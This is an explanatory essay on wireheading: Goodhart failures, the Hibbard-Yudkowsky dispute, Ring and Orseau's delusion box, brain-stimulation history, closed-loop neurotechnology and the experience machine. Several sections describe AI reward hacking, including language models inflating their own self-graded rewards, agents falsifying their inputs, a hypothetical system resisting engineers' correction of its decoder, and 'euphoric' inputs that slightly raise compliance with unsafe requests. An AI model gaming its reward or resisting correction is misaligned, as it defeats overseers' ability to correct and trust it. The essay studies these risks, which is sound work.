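Changing a link affects only that link and those to its right. If the system sets the reading, the marker and the feeling stay as they were. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing pupils' grades, which adds nothing to what the pupils have learned. If the system sets the marker, the reading still matches the marker but no longer indicates the feeling. If it sets the feeling, the marker and the reading are both correct, and the only thing lost is the feeling's connection to the rest of the person's life, which would not trouble a hedonist.

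In adversarial failures, somebody with different aims exploits the measure. In the standard example, which may be untrue, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. If the city paid residents for high scores, some might lend their headsets to more cheerful friends. An AI system that receives the score as its reward is in the same position as the cobra breeders, and could use any of the four kinds of wireheading. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be useful. That seems fair, since an adversary works through the other three mechanisms, but the label is a reminder that someone may be deliberately looking for them.

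### Hibbard's loving machines

The best-known dispute over such a target was about measuring happiness from faces rather than brains. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. Hibbard himself warned of one danger, that a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love for each of her children as a better model.

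Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of the risks from AI, objected on a mailing list in 2003 that a happiness drug, which he called euphoride, would satisfy this target, as would vast numbers of tiny mannequins with happy faces. He said the machine would appear to work until it was able to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it could win the resulting fight. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that an intelligent machine would have a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with things like drug addiction. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

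Yudkowsky later asked whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) answered in *Re: Two draft papers* that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled. Yudkowsky (2006) insisted in *Re: Two draft papers* that the problem applied to learning from labelled examples and reinforcement in general, not just to a clumsy version of Hibbard's idea.

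*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) sets out the reasoning. Suppose a machine is trained to recognise happiness from three smiles, with frowns, cats, a boat and a car as counterexamples. It later encounters a microscopic smiley face. One rule that fits all the examples counts the face as a smile, and another that fits them equally well does not. People choose the second rule because they know what they want the machine to do, but that knowledge is not in the examples. Likewise, a brain decoder's training examples do not determine whether a score of 30 should count as well-being.

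Being able to tell a smiling person from a picture of one is not enough if the measure that rewards a machine gives both a high score. Hibbard was right that a very intelligent machine could tell them apart. Yudkowsky also argued that even perfect recognition of smiles would not help, because a powerful machine could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this kind of outcome its usual name, perverse instantiation, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set it. In one of his examples, a machine whose goal is to make us happy implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom pointed out that the machine may understand that we meant something else and still do this, because its goal is to make us happy, not to do what we meant.

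To block some of these outcomes, Hibbard proposed in the 2006 discussion that the machine should count dead people as maximally unhappy, give unhappiness more weight than happiness, and average across people so that it would gain nothing just by changing their number. These rules remove the reward for killing someone who is miserable, but they do not stop the machine from raising the average by adding happier people. If the city's three residents average 6 and three newcomers each score 9, the new average is 7.5, although none of the original residents is any happier.

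Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, objected that the machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. He added that if its target was long-term life satisfaction, it could do the same with their "satisfaction centres". Hibbard (2006) later replied that we wouldn't recognise such people as satisfied with their lives, because we expect satisfied people to be active, love others and have meaningful work. This reply has some force if the machine considers how people live, but much less if its target is computed only from the brain, because a decoder doesn't measure whether somebody has friends or a job.

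By 2008 Hibbard was proposing people's long-term life satisfaction as the target. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) conceded that this was a mistake, because a machine with this target would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, but considered it moot.

The dispute has continued with newer systems. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticises prominent researchers who expect powerful AI to learn from reinforcement and believe they already know roughly how to make it care about human welfare.

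### A system that controls its own input

In all of these examples the machine has to do something to people or their surroundings, but to falsify the reading it only needs to control what it receives. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what ideal agents with unlimited computing power would do with such control. It describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the world. The agent sends the box a program, and the box applies it to everything the agent would otherwise observe.

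An agent that maximises reward would set its reward permanently to 1, the maximum. To see when, let P be the probability it assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P × 1. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if we assume that the agent would get perfect reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

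P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), or P > 1/(2 − r̄)

This happens once the agent is two-thirds sure that the box exists if honest work earns an average of 0.5, or about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9. Raising the average can delay the change, but prevents it only if honest work earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau argued that an agent with a fixed goal would also use the box if the goal depended only on its observations. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would use it too, since it could feed itself something easy to predict. Of the four kinds of agent they considered, only the one that sought knowledge would not keep using the box, because it could learn nothing about the outside world from it.

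They then let the environment change the agent's program. In the special case they analysed, the reward-maximising agent behaved exactly like an agent whose only aim was to survive, because it could already give itself the maximum reward and would lose it only if something changed its program. In the city, a system that had falsified the headset readings might likewise have a strong reason to stop engineers from repairing it.

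Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considered the delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rats, which could also act to raise their own reward. But the rats got their reward through their brains. For an AI with a brain-based target, the box would correspond to tampering with the data it receives about us, which might neither harm nor help us.

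### Language models that grade themselves

Ring and Orseau's agents are too idealised to build, but Africa and Ting tested a simple version of the problem on real language models. They first proved a condition under which wireheading is worth more to a system than honest work. For example, if honest work yields an average reward of at most 0.7 and a wireheading action always yields 1, choosing to wirehead now is worth at least 0.3 more than choosing honest work, however much the system values future reward. The proof assumes that the wireheading action is available in every situation and always yields the full reward, so it does not cover a system whose overseers might catch and penalise it.

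The experiment trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the control condition, the reward came from an external score of the model's answer. In a second condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on its reward. In a third, its grade was the reward. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from the effect of being asked for a grade.

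When the models graded their own summaries, their grades exceeded the actual scores by about 0.92 if the grades determined the reward and by about 0.55 if they did not. Control over the reward therefore accounts for roughly 0.37 of the inflation. Some of the other 0.55 may come from the scoring method, which compares a summary's wording with a reference version and can give a good summary a low score for using different words. But Llama's summaries also got worse when it controlled its reward, scoring about 0.05 compared with about 0.20 in the control condition.

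Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. In arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades while getting about 75% of the answers right, so a system can do useful work and wirehead at the same time. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst where the right answer is unclear. If so, a measure of well-being would be prone to inflation, since it is harder to check than a summary.

The experiment shows that training can lead a model to exploit a reward it controls. Africa and Ting gave the model that control, so the experiment does not show that a model would try to gain it on its own.

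### Do trained systems pursue their reward?

One objection to this argument is that training a system with a reward does not necessarily make it want the reward. In many training methods, reward strengthens whatever the system has just done. A child whose parents praise her for reading may come to love books and stop caring about the praise. Similarly, a system rewarded in training for arranging concerts and repairing parks might simply acquire the habit of doing those things. If it never tampered with a headset during training, the reward would not have strengthened that behaviour.

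In a related argument, Heylighen says that language models take their goals from the people who prompt them, whereas living things have their own goals because they have to keep themselves alive. The models also absorb human values from their training text, so a model might understand that a city asking for happier residents doesn't want them drugged.

These are good reasons to doubt that every trained system will wirehead, but they are weaker for a system that predicts the results of its actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted score. Such a system does pursue the score, and it can plan to tamper with it without ever having tried. Heylighen's argument also does not cover cases where the user asks the system to raise the number itself, or where engineers later train the model on that number until what it has learned about people's wishes no longer guides it.

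A system without such plans can also wirehead by accident. Tomasik (2014) gives the example of a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a lightbulb forever. A learning system that found a drug-like shortcut during training would repeat it without understanding why it worked.

The marker can rise without the feeling even when people do the optimising and no machine is trying to raise it. Suppose the city tests 10,000 pieces of music and plays residents the one that produces the highest headset readings. If some of the pieces raise the marker without giving pleasure, perhaps because they are tense and hard to ignore, the selection will favour them.

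### Would the system refuse to tamper?

Another objection concerns systems that do plan. Tomasik considers an AI that could rewrite its own code so that it always registered maximum reward. This plan looks perfect if the AI judges it by the goals it will have afterwards, but terrible if the AI judges it by its current goals, because it would stop working towards them. Hibbard similarly argues that he does not become a methamphetamine addict because he cares now about his health and his wife, and knows that an addict would stop caring about them. Tomasik calls his argument speculative, and mentions having heard of AI systems that did wirehead themselves.

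Everitt and Hutter distinguish a reward agent, which maximises the reward it expects to observe, from a utility agent, which maximises the expected value of the state of the world. Their remedy for wireheading is meant to make a system that learns from reward behave like a utility agent. A utility agent has no reason to fake its observations, but it may still have a reason to wirehead people, depending on which states of the world it values.

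The table gives invented figures for the city, on a scale from 0 to 1. The residents start at 0.4.

| Action | Reading | Marker | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve residents' lives | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Falsify the reading | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Drive the marker without the feeling | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Produce the feeling directly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace residents with people who are easy to please | 1 | 1 | 1 |

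If the system maximises the reading, all four kinds of wireheading work better than improving people's lives. If it maximises the marker, falsifying the reading no longer helps, but the other three kinds still work better. If it maximises the feeling, driving the marker alone doesn't help either, but producing the feeling directly and replacing the residents still work better than improving their lives.

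It may be hard even to prevent a system from driving the marker. To build a system that maximises the feeling, engineers have to specify what the feeling is, and at present their best specification would be a decoder. The system would then still be maximising the marker.

The refusal to tamper also applies only to the system's own goals. An AI that refused to wirehead itself could still wirehead us, because both choices would serve its present goal of raising the number measured in our brains. Tomasik expects such systems to guard their goals carefully. If the engineers found that the decoder was wrong and tried to correct it, the system would judge the correction by the old decoder and might try to prevent it.

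## What has happened when brain states were stimulated or optimised?

Animals and people have gone to great lengths to have their brains stimulated, but it is often unclear whether they enjoyed it. More recently, researchers have built systems that treat depression, choose music or train robots in response to brain activity. None of these systems was capable enough to test the argument that optimising a brain measure leads to wireheading. The closest test so far may be an experiment on language models rather than brains.

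### Rats and monkeys

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner noticed that rats kept returning to the place where they had received electrical stimulation of the septal area, a region near the midline of the brain. In 1954, they reported that rats would press a lever for short bursts of this current. In later experiments with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, rats pressed several thousand times an hour. They put up with stronger electric shocks to get stimulation than to get food. When both were available for only a limited time each day, some rats chose stimulation over food to the point of starvation.

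*The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes similar behaviour in animals with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Rats ran uphill and jumped over hurdles to reach the lever, and some pressed it for 24 hours or more until they dropped from exhaustion. According to an unpublished story from an air-force base, macaques gripped the control so tightly that the experimenter could not prise it away.

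How hard animals work for brain stimulation shows how much they want it, but is weaker evidence that they like it. Animals that work to turn stimulation on will often work to turn it off, so it may become unpleasant as it continues. In 1991, Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used the taste-reactivity test to measure liking more directly. They found that hypothalamic stimulation made rats eat more without making them like the taste more.

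If we measured well-being by how hard an animal works for something, these rats would score very high. They are probably the best example of raising a marker of well-being without producing the feeling, although the stimulation itself may have felt good.

### Heath's patients

Some of the most famous first-hand descriptions of what brain stimulation feels like come from unethical experiments by the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University in New Orleans. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* discusses one that his group published in 1963. A 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures, which the researchers had labelled as rewarding or aversive. He could stimulate himself with a lever and a button, while the researchers kept changing which electrode each one activated. The article presents this as a clear example of mind control, because earlier animal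 studies had shown that such electrodes let an experimenter control behaviour predictably.

The best-known patient, whom Heath called B-19 in 1972, was a young gay man. Heath and his colleague Charles Moan stimulated the man's septal area to try to make him heterosexual, and arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute while they recorded his brain activity. This was not treatment, because homosexuality is not an illness. As a psychiatric patient, he would also have found it hard to refuse.

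Heath reported that the current gave B-19 "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth". B-19 also protested whenever the researchers took the control away, and pleaded to use it a few more times. The pleading is evidence that B-19 wanted the stimulation, but the evidence of pleasure depends on Heath's account. Heath had a stake in the result because his method relied on pleasure to change what attracted the patient. Berridge and Kringelbach's doubts about pleasure electrodes seem reasonable, though B-19 may well have felt something pleasant.

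Other researchers' patients provide better evidence that stimulation can feel good. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* reviews attempts to relieve severe pain by stimulating the septal area. In one study, only one of six patients got satisfactory relief, but the others felt comfortable even though they still noticed the pain. In another, 12 of 19 patients got partial relief, and a stronger current produced a feeling of well-being and relaxation. A third researcher reported unpleasant effects, including flushing and nausea.

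Surbeck, Bouthillier and Nguyen (2013), in *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes*, describe a patient who had electrodes in the brain because of epilepsy. Stimulation in either hemisphere produced the ecstasy of orgasm on its own. They knew of no earlier case. This single case shows that a current can produce intense pleasure directly, but not that surgeons could do this reliably in other people.

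### A woman with her own dial

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus to treat chronic pain and could stimulate her own brain at home. Stimulation also caused erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively.

*Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (Mind Hacks, 2008) quotes a case report on a woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implant. At the worst times she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. Sometimes she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. Over the last two years of self-stimulation, she also had frequent attacks of anxiety, felt detached from herself, drank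 water compulsively and did almost nothing.

She seems to have experienced both pleasure and compulsion. Her erotic sensations suggest that the current directly produced a pleasant feeling, at least at first. But her requests for help suggest that she kept wanting the current even when she wished she didn't. A measure taken only during stimulation might have missed most of her distress.

Portenoy and colleagues also recorded her brain's response to stimulation. Glucose use rose in both hemispheres and a deficit on the right side disappeared, but her EEG did not change. A modern decoder might detect a change in such an EEG that doctors in 1986 could not. Still, the case is a warning that a brain measure can miss a powerful effect on feelings and behaviour, and that a scan can look more normal while a person's life gets worse.

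### Patients who asked to feel happier

Doctors who control a patient's brain stimulation have to decide how happy the patient should be. "How Happy Is Too Happy?", a 2012 medical paper discussed in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, is about a patient with an electrode in the nucleus accumbens who asked for more stimulation in order to feel happier. The request is better evidence of pleasure than lever pressing, because the patient gave a feeling as the reason. But people can also ask for more of something because they crave it and expect to enjoy it, so even a calm request does not entirely separate liking from wanting.

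The paper found no convincing objection in principle to using brain stimulation to make people happier. It objected on practical grounds, citing little evidence of benefit, a risk of severe harm, and a high cost. It also argued that doctors should examine how the happiness affects each part of a patient's life, since it might help in some contexts and do damage in others.

Schermer's *Health, Happiness and Human Enhancement* describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who was very happy with her stimulation although it had not reduced her symptoms. Whether a doctor would call the treatment a success depends on whether they judged it by her symptoms alone or by her mood alone. In both patients, stimulation produced a feeling directly, without the severe harm that followed in Portenoy's case.

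### Stimulation that responds to depression

A closed-loop system uses recordings of brain activity to time stimulation, whereas in the cases so far a person decided when to stimulate. In 2021, Katherine Scangos and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco used such a system in a patient with treatment-resistant depression. When the implanted device detected a pattern of fast electrical activity in the amygdala that accompanied worse symptoms, it sent a short burst of current to an area that includes part of the ventral striatum. Kondoh, Etani and colleagues (2025) write in *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* that this stimulation, guided by neural signals in real time, relieved symptoms.

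The device followed a fixed rule of stimulating whenever the marker appeared. It did not look for new ways to reduce the marker, as an optimising system would. The researchers did the optimising beforehand, when they chose a marker that correlated with the patient's symptoms and a site where stimulation relieved them. They then judged the treatment by her symptoms.

If engineers instead adjusted the current automatically to make the marker appear as rarely as possible, they might find a setting that silenced this activity in the amygdala but left the patient just as depressed. Separate reports of her symptoms would reveal the problem, but someone would have to collect them and be willing to change the setting.

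It is also hard to tell from a single patient how much of the relief came from stimulating in response to the marker, since stimulation at regular times or the expectation of getting better might have helped too. The recordings that Sameer Sheth's laboratory made in three depressed patients may lead to better markers, but they were not a trial of closed-loop treatment.

### Choosing music by EEG

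A closed loop can also work through ordinary experience. Kondoh and colleagues at Keio University in Japan built a system that chooses songs using EEG from electrodes in the listener's ears. They wanted to produce chills, the goosebumps or shivers that some people get when they find music intensely pleasurable.

Each of 24 participants first listened to three songs they had chosen, which had given them chills before, and three songs chosen by another participant. The researchers built two models for each person. One used a song's sound to predict the listener's pleasure. The other classified the listener's EEG by whether it resembled the EEG recorded during their own songs or the other participant's. The second model was right 73.6% of the time on data it had not been trained on.

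The system then ranked 7,225 songs from the Japanese charts and made four playlists for each person, two meant to increase pleasure and two meant to reduce it. In one playlist of each kind, the system chose songs using only the acoustic model. In the other, it decoded pleasure from the EEG during each song and used this to update the ranking. Twenty people provided usable ratings.

| Playlist | Average number of chills | Average pleasure (0–100) |
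|---|---|---|
| Increase pleasure, with EEG | 10.50 | 69.5 |
| Increase pleasure, sound only | 9.50 | 60.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, sound only | 6.25 | 51.1 |
| Reduce pleasure, with EEG | 4.90 | 49.2 |

Comparing the first two rows shows what the EEG added. Average pleasure was 9.4 points higher with EEG (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 22.5), and there was one more chill. Neither difference was statistically significant. Keio University's press release, *脳波で「鳥肌が立つ音楽」を選曲* (2026), reported that the EEG-based playlist produced significantly more chills and pleasure than the other playlists. That was true for some comparisons with the playlists meant to reduce pleasure, but not for the comparison with the playlist based on the acoustic model alone.

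EEG may still be useful, because 20 people were too few to reliably detect an improvement of 9 points, which would be worth having. Judging by how much the participants differed, a study would need about 70 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

The EEG-based playlist did clearly beat the acoustic one on the pleasure decoded from the EEG, which the system also used to choose songs. We would expect this result if the system had learned to raise the decoded pleasure without making people feel more pleasure. We would also expect it if the EEG helped people find music they enjoyed but their ratings were too noisy to show it.

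The decoder might also have learned to detect familiarity rather than pleasure, since people know their own favourite songs. Or it might have recognised the brain's response to particular sounds, because the researchers tested it on a held-out tenth of the recordings, which came from the same six songs as the training data. Training it on songs that were equally familiar but differed in how much people enjoyed them would help to separate these possibilities.

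*A groove brain-music interface for enhancing individual experience of urge to move* applies almost the same design to the urge to move to music. Its EEG-based playlist also received the highest average ratings. Researchers can easily switch the target from pleasure to an urge, and the method will raise whatever they train the decoder to detect.

### Robots that learn from brain signals

Researchers have also used brain signals to train machines. When we see a mistake, our brains produce an electrical response called an error-related potential. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) used recordings of this response to help a simulated robot arm learn to move an object past obstacles.

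The arm received an ordinary reward for succeeding and a penalty for collisions. A decoder also estimated the probability p that a person watching would see its latest action as a mistake. The total reward was

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

where α controls how much the brain signal matters. If p is 0.9 and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If p is 0.2, it gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

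| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate (± spread) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

Noise may explain the fall just as well as Goodhart's law, by which a little optimisation of the brain signal would help and too much would do harm. The decoder makes mistakes, and a larger weight gives those mistakes more influence over what the arm learns. Kim and colleagues attribute the fall to noise, which they think pushed the arm towards overly cautious movements.

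The differences may also be partly due to chance. If the spreads are standard deviations, they are close to the largest possible for rates between 0 and 1, so most results must have been near complete failure or complete success. With five training runs for each weight, the standard error of the difference between 0.37 and 0.14 would be about 0.25, which is larger than the difference. With 60 independent runs for each weight, it would be about 0.07, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the fall.

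The simulated arm also could not have wireheaded anyone, because nothing it did could change the brains that produced the EEG. Other researchers had recorded the EEG earlier from 12 people as they watched a different robot. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched those people's reactions with the simulated arm's actions, so it is hard to say what the arm was learning from the signal.

A better test for Goodhart's law would track the decoder's average output as well as the success rate. If the output became more and more favourable while the arm succeeded less often, the arm would probably be exploiting the decoder's errors. Researchers could also replace the brain signal with random numbers of the same size. If success fell just as much, noise would be enough to explain the fall.

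Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) to record brain activity in 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot and two simple video games. fNIRS shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood oxygen. The researchers used decoders to classify how good the play was from these recordings. The average F1 score, which combines the share of actual cases a decoder finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 67% for two levels of performance and 46% for three.

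Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated robot. Adding the brain signal to the reward made little or no difference. The robot learned faster when the signal adjusted its Q-values, which are its estimates of how much future reward each action will bring. This advantage shrank when the researchers deliberately added errors to the decoder's output. That supports their claim that the brain signal was helping, and it shows that noise can reduce performance without wireheading.

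The fNIRS decoders learned to predict how well the machine was performing, according to programs that already played well. The person watching might have judged the performance differently, as the 2026 study acknowledges. An error signal also doesn't measure well-being, because someone can notice a robot's mistake calmly or even be delighted by it.

### Euphorics for language models

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, optimised a measure much more strongly than any of the brain studies had. *AI Wellbeing*, the Center's summary of research by Richard Ren and colleagues, describes how AI systems behave as though some experiences were good for them and others bad, whether or not they feel anything. It calls this functional wellbeing.

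Ren's team adopted Kahneman's idea of experienced utility. They gave each of 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier (Williams, 2026, *Do bots feel bad?*). They also asked models to rate, from 1 to 7, how happy single conversations had made them.

From the choices, they estimated an average utility μ for each experience and a standard deviation σ, which reflects how much its value varies from one comparison to the next. In a model of this kind, the probability of choosing A over B is

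P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. In the published list, writing good news scored +1.09, coding +0.70 and users' attempts to get round safety rules −1.63. If σ were 1 for each, the model would choose writing good news over coding 61% of the time, and coding over the attempts to break its rules 95% of the time.

The choices were fairly consistent, especially in larger models. Models also tended to end low-scoring conversations when they had a tool to do so. Across 42 models, the average correlation between the choices and the ratings was 0.47, which suggests that the two measures are related, but the correlation is too low to treat them as interchangeable.

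The researchers then searched for inputs that scored as high as possible, which they called euphorics. Some were pleasant descriptions of sunlight, fresh bread and loved ones. The Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing* mentions that models preferred inputs about cosy afternoons to ones about curing cancer. To make image euphorics, the researchers started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's preference. The results still looked like noise to people, but models described them as kittens, smiling faces or lush gardens.

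*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an independent walkthrough of the study, reports that on one model, an image's score began at about −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps and settled near +4.5 by the end of the 500-step search. When the researchers mixed images with 644 text descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above at least 97% of the text. The images did not noticeably harm the models' performance on standard tests.

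They also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the search had used only the paired choices. In another experiment, models chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options and had to learn from experience what each one showed. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the option that led to euphoric images 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

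The result most like wireheading concerns the study's AI Wellbeing Index, the share of a fixed set of conversations that a model does not experience as clearly negative. Euphoric images, which look like static, raised the index from 79.3% to 96.3% without kinder treatment or more interesting work. A company that had promised to raise its models' scores on this index could have done so just by showing them these images.

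Whether this falsified a reading or directly produced a state depends on what the index measures. Ren's team argues that the choices, the ratings and the tone of the models' writing probably reflect something they share, because all three improved when the search optimised only one. But if noise makes a model represent a basket of kittens, we would expect it to choose the image, call itself happy and write cheerfully even if it felt no pleasure. A person who mistook a coat for an old friend would also smile and say they were pleased, though we have good reason to think their pleasure is real.

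Williams argues that such experiments do not adequately distinguish pleasure from preferences, judgements of value and role-play. In an interview for *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo raised a similar doubt about whether a model is expressing its own feelings or representing what a helpful assistant would feel.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes tests that could help. Several measures should agree, and the supposed state should predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The euphoric images partly pass the first test, and the experiment with unlabelled options begins to address the second. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* describes a result that would count against the images, in which a model expresses happiness while its written reasoning and other behaviour stay negative. The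 model might then still be in a bad state that it has stopped expressing.

The images worked only on the models the researchers made them for. Offering the images as a reward also made models slightly more willing to comply with unsafe requests, usually by less than 5 percentage points. Anyone who can optimise a model's preferences may therefore gain some control over what it does.

The search in *AI Wellbeing* can also run in reverse to make dysphorics, which produce bleak text and very low scores. The researchers take no position on whether current AI systems feel anything, and the abstract says these systems are not necessarily conscious. But after making some dysphorics, the team advised against further work of this kind without strong support from the research community, because it might make the models suffer if they were conscious.

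## Is wireheading a failure if the happiness is real?

Wireheading is a failure on any view if it leaves everyone feeling the same as before, for example when an AI system falsifies a city's headset readings or changes the brain marker without changing how people feel. Views differ when a drug or an electric current gives someone real pleasure. A hedonist thinks this is good for the person, because well-being consists only of pleasure. Most other philosophers think it leaves out something important, though they disagree about what.

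Hedonists can object to many actual cases too. The woman who stimulated her own thalamus had years of anxiety, so her implant may have left her with less pleasure overall. Someone who lies in bed enjoying the stimulation also does nothing for anybody else. To see what the two sides disagree about, we have to suppose that the pleasure lasts, has no bad side effects and leaves other people no worse off.

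### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine comes close to meeting these conditions. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, friendly beings from another galaxy offer to connect you for the rest of your life. The machine can give you the experience of writing a great poem or of being loved, and once inside you won't remember choosing it. Everyone else has the same offer, so nobody needs you to stay behind. The argument against hedonism goes like this:

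1. If hedonism is true, connecting would be better for you, since you would feel more pleasure.
2. Most people judge that it would not be better for them.
3. The best explanation of this judgement is that contact with reality is good for us in itself.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Most people value money, but we don't conclude that money is good in itself, because people value it for what it buys. Hedonists look for a similar explanation of why people value reality.

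In a 2020 survey, PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the experience machine and 13% said they would. But a parent might refuse for the sake of the children, which would not be evidence against hedonism. PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts* considers whether the survey should have asked if entering was rational. Telling people to ignore their obligations may not help much. In a 2018 experiment by Löhr, philosophers gave answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son".

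### Do people just prefer the life they have?

Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation, status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and could now leave. Of the 24 told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 21 chose to stay. Half of those told that they were really millionaires in Monaco also chose to stay. *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still defends this explanation and adds that people may refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

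The prison result proves little, since someone could value reality and still prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. The Monaco result is more of a problem for Nozick, because nearly everyone who cared greatly about reality should have left. But leaving the machine also means losing everyone you know. According to *Experience machine experiments*, a later paper by Dan Weijers, the philosopher Basil Smith argued that wanting to keep one's relationships may be perfectly rational. This only partly helps Nozick, because the friends in the machine may not be real. Someone who stays for their sake seems to care more about how friendship feels than about whether it is real.

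Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented Nozick's original thought experiment to 79 students, and 66 (84%) preferred reality to the machine. About a third of those 66 gave reasons that broke the rules of the thought experiment, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction. Without those students, about 44 of 57 still chose reality, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the result.

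Weijers then tried to remove the bias by asking students about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He now has to choose the machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. About 55% of 77 students thought the machine would be best for him. With so few students, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 43% to 66%, and Weijers concluded that the scenario gave no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

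Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine, but his own results suggest that it is only part of the explanation. In an earlier version of the experiment, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had already spent half his life in one, compared with 48% of 93 students when he had not. The difference is 12 points (95% confidence interval about −1 to 25), while the answers about Boris and those about Nozick's machine differ by almost 40 points. Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself may explain some of the rest.

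### How much is reality worth?

Boris would have much more pleasure in the machine, so students could have chosen it for him even if they thought reality matters. Rowland tested this in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017) by telling 81 people that Boris would be equally happy either way. This time, 73 (90%) chose reality.

These results fit together if people value both pleasure and reality. Suppose that contact with reality is worth k points of pleasure to someone. They should choose the machine only if

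pleasure in the machine − pleasure in reality > k

In Rowland's version the left side is zero, so any positive k makes reality the better choice. In Weijers's version the left side is large, and about half of the students apparently thought it was larger than k. Rowland suggests that many people think reality is good for us but pleasure matters more.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. This criticism seems too harsh, because Rowland also asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A better objection is that even someone who was 99% sure of hedonism should choose reality, because there is a 1% chance that it makes Boris's life better without reducing his pleasure. The experiment therefore shows that few people are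 certain that k is zero, but not that people think k is large.

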